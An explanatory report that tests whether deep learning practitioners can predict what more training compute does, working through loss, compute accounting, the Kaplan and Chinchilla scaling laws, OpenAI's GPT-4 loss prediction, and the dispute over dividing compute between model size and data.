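# Do deep learning practitioners know what more computing power will do? Expert intuition compared with scaling laws

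## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's prominent AI systems, including chatbots. A programmer sets up a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers little by little until the function does well on a large set of examples. In recent years, companies have improved their systems in large part by making the networks bigger and using more computation to train them. Large investments depend on how much the next increase will improve these systems, and the natural people to ask are the ones who build the networks.

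One sceptical claim is that people who can program and train neural networks know no better than anyone else what doubling or quadrupling the computing power will do, so asking them is no use. This report calls these people practitioners, meaning those who design, program or train neural networks for a living, in a company or a university.

A practitioner can know how to build and train a network without knowing what more computing power will enable it to do. She knows gradient descent, the procedure that nudges each adjustable number in whichever direction reduces the error. She also knows how to stack the network's layers, the stages that process data between input and output, and how to build the data pipeline that cleans the text and feeds it to the chips. If her budget quadruples, the program hardly changes. She increases a few settings for the network's width and depth, adds more text,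 and runs more machines for longer. If the new network can find the error in a proof and the old one couldn't, the difference lies in the adjustable numbers, which nobody wrote, and not in any line of the program.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the field in much the same way. He says the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text, and that most other techniques only harness it. He considers this process simpler and less interpretable than ordinary software, which modern AI can resemble from a distance because each capability seems to have a separate technique behind it.

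Practitioners may know from watching many training runs what more computing power will do, even if they can't derive it, just as a baker who knows no chemistry can know what more yeast does to a loaf. But predicting the result of the largest run yet is like predicting how a loaf four times larger than any ever baked will turn out. Finding out whether experience with small runs carries over to the largest one requires checking the record, and some technical terms are needed to understand it.

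### From text to loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Tokens are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, so that the model would have given the actual next token a slightly higher probability. The procedure repeats this for trillions of tokens. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size, and the number of training tokens, D, is the amount of data. Developers usually train the model further after pretraining, for example with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for good answers or completed tasks.

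Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 1, the loss is 0; if it was one half, the loss is 0.69; and if it was one tenth, the loss is 2.30. Researchers average this over text kept out of the training data. This average is also called log-perplexity.

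No model can reduce the loss to zero. After the words "my sister's name is", even a perfect predictor must divide its probability among many names. The blogger dynomight explains in *First principles on AI scaling* that language anyone could predict completely would carry no information. The loss that even a perfect predictor would have is called the irreducible loss. Its size is uncertain, which Pachocki lists among the drawbacks of using loss to track progress.

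A more serious drawback, which Pachocki also grants, is that loss does not correspond directly to any task people care about. People want to know whether a chatbot can repair a program or translate a contract, so researchers score and compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. The definition of loss does not determine what a model with a given loss will score on a given benchmark. Most of the dispute about what practitioners know concerns this relationship between loss and benchmark scores.

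### Counting compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Compute is an amount rather than a speed, so a thousand chips working for a week deliver the same compute as one of those chips working for a thousand weeks.

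For an ordinary language model, the training compute C follows from the size and the data by a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 has a simple origin. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to change each parameter means going back through the network in the other direction, and that costs about twice as much, so another 4. (The rule leaves out some smaller costs. In networks that use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, N should count only that fraction.)

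For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A chip running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations per second would take almost nineteen years to do this many, and a thousand such chips would take about a week.

The rule also shows that the sceptical claim is imprecise, because there are several ways to double this model's training compute. One can build it with 140 billion parameters and keep the text the same, keep the 70 billion parameters and use 2.8 trillion tokens, or raise both by a factor of about 1.4. Each option uses the same compute, but there is no reason to assume that the resulting models are equally good. So a practitioner who is asked what twice the compute will do can reasonably ask how it will be divided between parameters and text before anyone faults her for not answering.

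### Power laws and straight lines

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to measurements, relating loss to parameters, tokens or compute. It usually takes the form of a power law, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss (whatever lies above the irreducible part) by 0.8:

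| Compute | Reducible loss | Logarithm of compute | Logarithm of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1 | −0.10 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 2 | −0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 3 | −0.29 |

In the two right-hand columns (base-10 logarithms), log loss falls by about 0.1 each time log compute rises by 1, which makes a straight line. If L is the reducible loss, C is compute, and L = a × C^(−b), then log L = log a − b × log C, which is a line with slope −b. Here b is about 0.097, so doubling compute lowers the reducible loss by about 6.5%.

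The line shows steady progress in one sense, but equal distances on a logarithmic axis stand for equal multiples, not equal amounts. In the table, the first step down requires 9 extra units of compute and lowers the loss by 0.20, while the last requires 900 and lowers it by 0.13.

Real measurements can follow such lines closely. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) reproduce earlier results showing that loss falls in a straight line against compute, data and model size, with only tiny deviations over several orders of magnitude. They add that machine learning experiments in general often give noisier results.

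### Three versions of the claim

With these terms in hand, the sceptical claim comes apart into three.

- The strong version: practitioners know nothing special about more compute, neither what it does to loss nor what it does to abilities.
- The middle version: they know what it does to loss, but not which abilities will come with the lower loss.
- The mild version: they know something about both, but only roughly.

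Different evidence would refute each version of the claim, so it matters which one a critic means. The strong version fails if practitioners can predict a large model's loss before training it. The middle version would survive that result. To refute it, someone would have to predict which abilities will appear and at what scale, and be right more often than chance. The mild version is hard to refute until someone puts a number on "roughly".

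The middle version has had the most support from people inside the field. Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic put it forward in February 2022, arguing that large models combine a predictable loss with unpredictable specific capabilities. They compared this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a given day. Loss is an average over an enormous range of text, and any one task covers only a small part of that range, so performance on the task can change quickly while the average changes smoothly. They also said that their individual points were already explicit or implicit in other research.

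The first two items in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) are that models predictably become more capable as investment grows, and that many of their important behaviours emerge unpredictably. Later that year the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had taken a two-year position at OpenAI, wrote in *On being wrong about AI* that nobody understands deep learning well enough to predict "which capabilities will emerge at which scale".

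A recent statement is also the bluntest. In November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of its models' log-perplexity, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe as covering 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on held-out text from the company's own code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, responded that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" along the chart's vertical axis. (thezvi, the newsletter of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reprinted the remark beside its discussion of the chart.)

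Taken literally, Yudkowsky's remark is a little too easy to defend, because the vertical axis is the loss on a private dataset, and hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have made a prediction in those units. Loss also doesn't determine a model's abilities, since it covers only pretraining, which Mowshowitz reckons leaves out at least half of what matters. The remark is a stronger criticism of the people who did know the loss. OpenAI's Pachocki supports it on this point, writing that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

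The remark also leaves open whether anyone could predict the loss. It doesn't rule out coarser forecasts, for example that models would write working programs before they proved new theorems, or that they would write such programs by a certain year.

### Better than whom?

The phrase "no better than anyone else" compares practitioners with outsiders, but much of the argument is about how a practitioner's judgment compares with a formula. An engineer might predict the result of a training run better than any journalist and still be less accurate than a line fitted to five data points.

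The best-known argument for doubting that practitioners forecast better than outsiders is in Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay is about the arrival of AI with the full range of human abilities, not the effect of compute, but the same reasoning applies. Companies pay engineers to do what is difficult with this year's tools, so the work always feels difficult, and engineers can't use that feeling to predict how close the next advance is. Yudkowsky concluded that experts who called such AI distant had no model of future progress ("I think we're looking at no models"), rather than a wrong one.

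The essay's main evidence is an exchange at a conference panel. Yudkowsky asked the eminent researchers on it, most of whom had just agreed that such AI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any. The other was a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best result then was between 50 and 60%, and within months a new result reached about 70%. This is a single anecdote, told by a party to the dispute, and the forecast about the puzzles had not yet failed when Yudkowsky wrote. The silence may also be to the panel's credit, since Yudkowsky allows that most of them knew their field well enough to see how hard the question was.

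This doesn't mean that outsiders predicted any better. Aaronson recalls that Yudkowsky, too, seemed not to expect scaling neural networks to bring such advances, and was waiting for somebody to make a revolutionary discovery. It is also unclear who counts as an expert. *AI Timelines* (Karnofsky, 2021) asks why the field had no robust expert consensus on when transformative AI would arrive, and its full title puts "experts" in quotation marks. The people who are good at building networks may not be the ones who are good at forecasting them.

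Some specialists admit this about themselves. In the comments under Aaronson's post, the learning theorist Misha Belkin wrote that around 2010 researchers thought they understood the theory of learning reasonably well, and that it suggested progress of this kind should have been impossible. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, felt conflicted about the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions, which seemed to him to rest on little more than the idea that some things follow an exponential curve and so this will too. Yet they had proved better than Norvig's own, and over time he had come to lean towards Kurzweil's side. Norvig was conceding more to the method of extrapolating a curve than to an outsider's judgment. A blog comment is weak evidence, but it shows why the comparison between experts and a formula should be treated separately.

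Using the formula to predict loss is part of a practitioner's expertise. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that scaling laws move the development of large models away from artisanal trial and error and towards engineering, where a developer can calculate the resources that a given result requires. Once the formula's constants are public, an accountant can do that calculation as well as the engineer who measured them. But it takes an engineer to measure the constants by training a series of smaller models, and to judge whether the next model is similar enough to those models for the formula to hold.

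## What a doubling of compute does to a model's loss

A developer who wants to know the loss of a planned model doesn't have to rely on intuition. She can measure smaller models first, in roughly these steps:

1. Choose a training method and keep it the same throughout. It covers the network's architecture, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters), the source of the text and many smaller settings.
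2. Train many small models that differ in size, in amount of data or in both, and record the final loss of each.
3. Plot the losses on logarithmic axes and fit a curve to them.
4. Extend the curve to the compute of the planned model.
5. Train the planned model and see whether its loss lands on the curve.

Only the last step tests the prediction, and it is usually by far the most expensive. The evidence for scaling laws therefore includes many data points from small models but very few from large ones.

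### Measuring the slope

By 2017 practitioners widely believed that more data and bigger networks would improve results, but they couldn't say by how much. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the research arm of the Chinese company Baidu measured the improvement. They trained leading network designs for four kinds of task on growing portions of a dataset, starting with 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%. For each portion they searched for the network size that did best, scoring every network on the same held-out examples. The experiments took roughly fifty years of processor time, spread over many chips.

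On all four kinds of task the error fell as a power law in the amount of data. The slopes differed a great deal. (The last column follows from the exponent: an exponent of 0.128 means that a doubling multiplies the error by 2^(−0.128), or 0.915.)

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Fall in error when the data double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.0656 | 4.4% |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.0936 | 6.3% |
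| Translating German into English | Share of wrong tokens | 0.128 | 8.5% |
| Transcribing speech | Share of wrong characters | 0.299 | 18.7% |
| Naming the object in a photograph | Share of wrong answers | 0.309 | 19.3% |

Most earlier theory also predicted a power law, but with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. At 0.5, each doubling of the data would cut the error by 29%. These predictions greatly overestimated the benefit of more data, especially for language.

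In experiments by Hestness and colleagues, better designs lowered the loss curve but did not make it steeper. Two quite different kinds of network for predicting words had almost exactly the same exponent. Changing the optimizer in the character models lowered the whole curve by about 5% and left the slope nearly unchanged. They reported that they had not yet found anything that altered the exponent.

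Their larger language models began to have losses above the line, which they took as a hint that the training settings were wrong for the new size. Larger batches (the number of examples the network processes before each adjustment) and bigger adjustments usually closed much of the gap. This is useful practical advice, and it shows that engineers contribute something a formula can't. It also somewhat weakens the evidence that models follow the line, because they will appear to follow it if researchers tune each model until it reaches the line and then stop.

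### Kaplan's law for compute

Hestness and colleagues had varied the data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, most of them at OpenAI, measured the effect of compute as well. They used the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and trained it on text from web pages that users of the site Reddit had linked to and other users had voted up. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Over about eight orders of magnitude of compute, the loss followed a simple power law:

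L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how the developers cut it into tokens. It cancels out when one compares two amounts of compute:

- Doubling: L(2C) / L(C) = 2^(−0.050) ≈ 0.966, so the loss falls by about 3.4%.
- Quadrupling: L(4C) / L(C) = 4^(−0.050) ≈ 0.933, so the loss falls by about 6.7%.

That is the first definite answer to the question the sceptic thinks practitioners can't answer. It is rather discouraging, because ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss would take twenty doublings, or about a million times the compute.

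The law assumes that the developer trains the best model size for the compute budget, with enough text and suitable batch sizes. If model size or the amount of text is the limiting factor, a different curve applies. Given ample data and training, doubling the parameters alone lowered the loss by about 5%. For a large model with limited text, doubling the number of training tokens lowered it by about 6%.

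Kaplan and colleagues also found that many of the choices practitioners spend their time on made little difference. Changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss, so long as the number of parameters stayed the same. A network with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a network with 48 narrower layers. By their scaling law, one doubling of compute reduces the loss by a little more than 3%, so a competitor with twice the compute could have cancelled the advantage of an engineer with excellent judgment about network shapes.

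### A formula with a floor

Kaplan's law can't be true without limit, because with enough compute it lets the loss fall below the irreducible loss and on towards zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed a formula that includes the irreducible loss and treats size and data separately. They worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and fitted the formula to more than 400 training runs, with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

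L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

E is the irreducible loss. A / N^a is the penalty for limited network size, because even a perfectly trained network with N parameters can only approximate an ideal predictor. B / D^b is the penalty for limited training, because training uses only a sample of all possible text and adjusts the parameters only a limited number of times. Adding parameters shrinks only the size penalty, so a developer who enlarges the network without training it on more text eventually gains almost nothing.

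The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. One can put in the earlier example, the model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. (This is a real model, Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions.)

- Size penalty: (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 4,868, and 406.4 / 4,868 ≈ 0.0835.
- Training penalty: (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 2,517, and 410.7 / 2,517 ≈ 0.1632.
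- Loss: 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937.

If size and data grow by the same factor, doubling the compute multiplies each by √2. The size penalty then falls to 2^(−0.17) ≈ 0.889 of its previous value, and the training penalty to 2^(−0.14) ≈ 0.908. Quadrupling the compute doubles both size and data.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Training penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
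| Original | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0835 | 0.1632 | 1.937 |
| Doubled | 99 billion | 1.98 trillion | 0.0742 | 0.1481 | 1.912 |
| Quadrupled | 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.0660 | 0.1344 | 1.890 |

Doubling the compute lowers the loss from about 1.94 to 1.91, and quadrupling it lowers the loss to 1.89. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 14.4%, 14.8% and 15.1%, respectively, for the correct next token.

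A doubling lowers the loss by only 0.024. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that two runs could differ by roughly 0.02 just because they started from different random numbers, though their models were far smaller. Someone comparing just two models might therefore struggle to see the effect of a doubling. The pattern becomes clear only over many doublings, which may be one reason why everyday experience with networks is a poor guide to it.

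Loss falls by 1.3% here, compared with 3.4% under Kaplan's law. Much of the difference comes from the irreducible loss, which makes up 87% of the total at this scale and which no amount of compute can reduce. The remaining 13% falls by about a tenth with each doubling. For a model with 400 million parameters and 8 billion tokens, the same formula gives a 4.1% fall in total loss. Even for loss, the effect of a doubling depends on the starting scale, so a practitioner has to know that scale to predict the effect.

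How much one trusts the value of E also matters, because nobody has observed it. Hoffmann and colleagues inferred it from models whose losses were all above it. Mint's *Explained*, an article on OpenAI's 2026 disclosure of its models' losses, quotes Pachocki's view that as models approach this unknown floor, loss will seem to improve more slowly, but each small gain will correspond to a larger gain in intelligence. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that the distance to the floor might be a more meaningful measure than the loss. If they are right, the 1.3% understates the improvement, and the 10% fall in the reducible part is the better figure.

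The other constants are uncertain too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt based on a partial reconstruction of the original data, disputes the margins of error that Hoffmann and colleagues reported. Researchers have disagreed for longer about how to divide compute between model size and data, but the choice makes little difference for one doubling. With the published constants, using the whole doubling for more parameters gives a loss of 1.919, and using it all for more text gives 1.908.

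### The prediction of GPT-4's loss

Fitting a curve to finished runs is easier than predicting an unfinished one. The clearest successful prediction was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings until one works. The company therefore built its training systems to behave the same way at every scale, then tested whether they did.

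OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4 and measured their loss on its own code, which was not in the training data. Its staff fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the results, where a, b and c are constants, b is negative, and c is the irreducible loss. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results from it, they extended the curve to GPT-4's compute. GPT-4's final loss matched the prediction. The small models had each used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so the curve had to hold for at least ten doublings beyond the largest of them.

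This prediction shows that practitioners do have special knowledge of what more compute does to loss, contrary to the strong version of the sceptical claim. Someone without access to the small runs could not have made it. The engineers' skill went into making the small models and the large one similar enough for the curve to hold, and intuition about the large model's loss played no visible part.

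One success does not tell us how often such predictions succeed, and the technical report shows the accuracy on a chart without giving an error in figures. It also withholds GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders can't use the result to refine a law of their own. (OpenAI predicted part of GPT-4's score on a programming test as well, which is a different and harder problem.)

In November 2026, OpenAI published log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. These were measured on finished models, so they confirm that loss kept falling but don't show that anyone had forecast it.

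### Why there should be a power law at all

A line that has held for ten doublings may not hold for an eleventh. Knowing why it is a line would help us judge whether it will. Theorists have offered several explanations, two of which are especially easy to follow.

One explanation starts from the dimension of the data, the number of independent ways in which examples can differ. Suppose a model handles a new example by relying on the most similar ones in its training data. If examples differ in one respect, they lie along a line, and doubling their number halves the gaps between neighbours. If they differ in two respects, they lie on a sheet, and halving the gaps takes four times as many examples. In d dimensions it takes 2^d times as many. With D examples, the gap therefore shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the error is proportional to the gap, it follows a power law with exponent 1/d, so the curve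 is flatter when examples can differ in more ways.

Kaplan and colleagues mentioned a version of this idea, noting that in some simpler statistical models the exponent is very roughly one divided by the number of relevant features in the data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), which Kaplan co-wrote, belongs to the same line of theory. The idea explains well why different tasks have different slopes and why better designs don't change them, since a new design doesn't change the data.

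The dimensions this argument gives are less convincing. In its simplest form, it implies about 11 dimensions for web text, based on Kaplan's data exponent of 0.095, and about 3 for photographs, based on the photograph exponent of 0.309. Three is far too few for photographs of a thousand kinds of object. Letting the error depend on the square of the gap, or on a higher power, fixes this by raising the estimated dimension in proportion. But then the slope alone no longer tests the theory. Testing it also requires a separate measurement of the dimension, which is hard to get for ordinary text.

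The other explanation, known as the quantization model, starts from skills. Suppose that predicting text takes a huge number of separate pieces of knowledge, from common ones (a full stop comes before a capital letter) to very rare ones (the rules of an obscure card game). Suppose too that a model learns them in order of how often they are useful, and that the k-th most common is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+s)). A model that has learned the first n still makes mistakes on all the rest, and their frequencies add up to roughly:

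Σ (from k = n + 1 onwards) of k^(−(1+s)) ≈ n^(−s) / s

This is a power law in n. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its parameters, it is also a power law in N, with exponent s. To match Kaplan's exponent for model size, s would have to be 0.076.

This account fits the contrast that Ganguli and colleagues drew between loss, which falls smoothly, and abilities, which appear suddenly. Its weak point is that it derives the power law by assuming that the frequencies of skills already follow one, and it's not obvious how to list and count the skills in real text to check this.

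Both explanations predict the same straight line, so observing the line doesn't show which is right. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) judged that theory had rigorously explained the power law but not why error levels off at the bottom of the curve. Theorists were still looking for the cause of the power law in 2025, when *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* proposed redundancy as the explanation.

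In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws, which made it difficult to say when to trust them. They compared their results to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without reference to its molecules. Physicists eventually derived that law from the motion of molecules, and so learned under what conditions it fails. Practitioners who extend a loss curve still mostly lack a comparable theory from which to work out when it will fail.

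### What has to stay the same

A scaling law describes what happens when a developer changes only the scale. Kaplan's constants are specific to one collection of web text and one way of splitting it into tokens, and he and his colleagues warned that the numbers have no fundamental meaning. A different tokenizer (the program that splits the text) changes the loss per token even if the model is equally good. Comparing Hoffmann's 1.94 with OpenAI's 0.91 therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 is twice as good at prediction.

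Changing the text affects these trends less than one might expect. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia, the loss fell in parallel with the loss on the training text, differing from it by a roughly constant amount. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their own analysis on a different web collection and on code, and found much the same best balance between model size and amount of data. They specified that the model should see each piece of text no more than once, so the result does not cover developers who run out of new text and repeat the old, however much compute they have.

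A company's progress can depart far from a smooth curve when its method changes between models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then dropped sharply by GPT-6.2. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that this pattern is partly an artefact of measurement, but doubts it himself. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company attributes the rapid fall in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. Nobody could have predicted this sequence from Kaplan's law, which wasn't meant to predict it. Forecasting the loss of next year's model requires knowing both its method and its budget.

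### Where the line bends

Even with a fixed method, the curve is straight only in the middle. Hestness and colleagues described three regions. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing; in their photograph experiments, this lasted until it had about 25 pictures of each kind of object. With more data, the error follows a power law, which is the straight part, and it finally flattens when only irreducible error remains. They reached the flat region only in toy problems. A network that is too small for its data levels off much earlier. One of their speech models, with 1.7 million parameters, stopped improving after about 170 hours of recordings, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours.

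The curve can also bend in the middle. Kaplan's plot of loss against compute has a visible lump where the best network changes from one layer to two, and he and his colleagues left the one-layer networks out of the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues found a gentler bend in the curve of the lowest loss for each amount of compute. Lines fitted separately to the first, middle and last third of the points had different slopes, so a forecast from the smallest models would have differed from one based on the larger ones. They also had to use a fitting method that gives little weight to outliers, because a more ordinary method matched the small runs too closely and predicted the large ones badly.

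Some researchers therefore use broken scaling laws, formulas that join several straight stretches with smooth bends. Each bend needs extra constants for its position, its sharpness and the slope after it. Such a formula can describe a curve with bends very well after the fact, but if every measurement comes from before the curve begins to turn, the data can't be used to estimate where the bend will be.

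How much this matters depends on how far the curve is extrapolated. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.050 and derived one of 0.054 from a separate fit, which they considered excellent agreement. For one doubling of compute, the two values predict a fall in loss of 3.4% or 3.7%, a negligible difference. For a ten-thousandfold increase they predict 37% or 39%, and an unforeseen bend in the curve could cause a much larger error than that gap. A fitted curve is most reliable over short extrapolations, such as the sceptic's examples of doubling and quadrupling.

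Kaplan and colleagues calculated where their law for compute had to fail. They believed that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model and increase the data only slowly. But their law for data limits how low the loss can go with a given amount of text, and with enough compute, their law for compute would predict a loss below that limit. They estimated that this would happen at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP and a trillion parameters, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. That was several orders of magnitude beyond their largest experiments. Two years later, Chinchilla used about two thirds of that compute with only 70 billion parameters. The predicted breaking point depends on how the developer divides compute between parameters and text. Hoffmann and colleagues had concluded that data should grow as fast as the model, and if it does, the limit set by the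 data falls almost as quickly as the loss predicted from compute, so the two meet only at a much larger amount of compute.

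## The disputed split between model size and data

A developer with four times as much compute has to decide how much of it to use for a larger network and how much for more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for this choice, which influenced how several companies built very expensive models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that those models had far too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on.

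### Deriving the best split

The loss formula L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b adds a penalty for limited size and a penalty for limited training to the irreducible loss. If compute is fixed at C = 6ND, then D = C / (6N), and every added parameter reduces the text that the developer can afford. Substituting for D leaves a formula in N alone:

L(N) = E + A / N^a + B × (6N / C)^b

As N grows, the size penalty shrinks and the training penalty grows. The lowest loss is at the point where the derivative is zero, and multiplying the derivative by N gives a simple condition:

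a × (A / N^a) = b × (B / D^b)

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, a network that is 1% larger has a size penalty about 0.34% smaller, while the 1% of text given up for it makes the training penalty about 0.28% larger. At the best split these two changes cancel out. Solving for N and D gives:

N ∝ C^(b / (a + b)) and D ∝ C^(a / (a + b))

The two exponents add up to 1 because N times D has to grow in proportion to C. If a and b are equal, both exponents are 0.5. The irreducible loss doesn't affect the exponents, since it is the same for every split.

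### Two answers

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and the amount of data grows as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for model size in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which means that model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate.

| Increase in compute | Parameters (Kaplan) | Tokens (Kaplan) | Parameters and tokens (Hoffmann, exponent 0.5) |
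|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.5 times | 2 times each |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times each |

The two rules give fairly similar results when computing power quadruples. Kaplan's exponents cut the number of tokens per parameter to a twenty-fourth after a thousandfold increase, while Hoffmann's leave it unchanged.

Companies acted on the first answer. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, write that it influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and of several later models. Most developers trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, however large the network:

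| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Even so, DeepMind made Gopher smaller than the rule implied. For about the same compute, Kaplan's fitted formula gives a model of roughly 800 billion parameters.

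### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the compute DeepMind had used to train Gopher would have been better used on a model with 40 to 70 billion parameters. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as much text with the same compute budget.

| Benchmark | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
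| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, 64 examples given) | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also needed much less computing power to run.

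The comparison was imperfect. DeepMind had also changed the optimizer, the tokenizer and the mix of text, and the new optimizer lowered the loss even without the other changes. Chinchilla's much larger training set was more likely to contain some of the test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to the tests of pure text prediction. The comparison covered only one pair of large models, with none in between. But the gaps in performance are wide, and Porian and colleagues cite several later projects in which the 2022 rule also gave better models than the 2020 one.

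### Why the first fit was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to learning rate schedules. Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, gradually over a training run. Kaplan's team used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for nearly all its models, and took the losses for shorter runs from partway through. A model whose learning rate is still high at that point has a worse loss than one whose schedule ends there, so short runs looked worse than they needed to. This explanation was plausible, but although they showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, they didn't show that it changes the best split between model size and data.

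Porian and colleagues checked, using more than 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan's procedure, faults included, and then corrected one thing after another. On one of their two collections of web text, the exponent for model size changed like this:

| Procedure | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure, reproduced | 0.835 |
| Also counting the compute of the final layer | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.602 |
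| Also fitting the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 |

(Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88. The better-known 0.73 includes a correction for batch size.)

The schedule accounts for only about 0.03 of the change, and the last row reaches Hoffmann's answer without decreasing the learning rate. So the DeepMind researchers found the right split but misidentified the cause of the disagreement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a similar explanation, that Kaplan's team extrapolated from the early part of training.

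The largest correction is to count the compute used by the final layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out omits about 10% of the compute for the larger models in the experiment and about 90% for the smallest. As an invented example, if compute grows 100-fold and the best model size grows tenfold, the true exponent is 0.5. A researcher who counts the large model in full but only a fifth of the small model's parameters, and therefore a fifth of its compute, will see size grow 50-fold and compute 500-fold. She will calculate an exponent of log 50 / log 500, or about 0.63.

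Warmup is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's team gave every model the same warmup, about 1.6 billion tokens long. For the smallest models, the best total amount of text was no more than that, so they needed extra text to get through the warmup. This made the best amount of data look too high at small scale, and its growth with scale look too slow.

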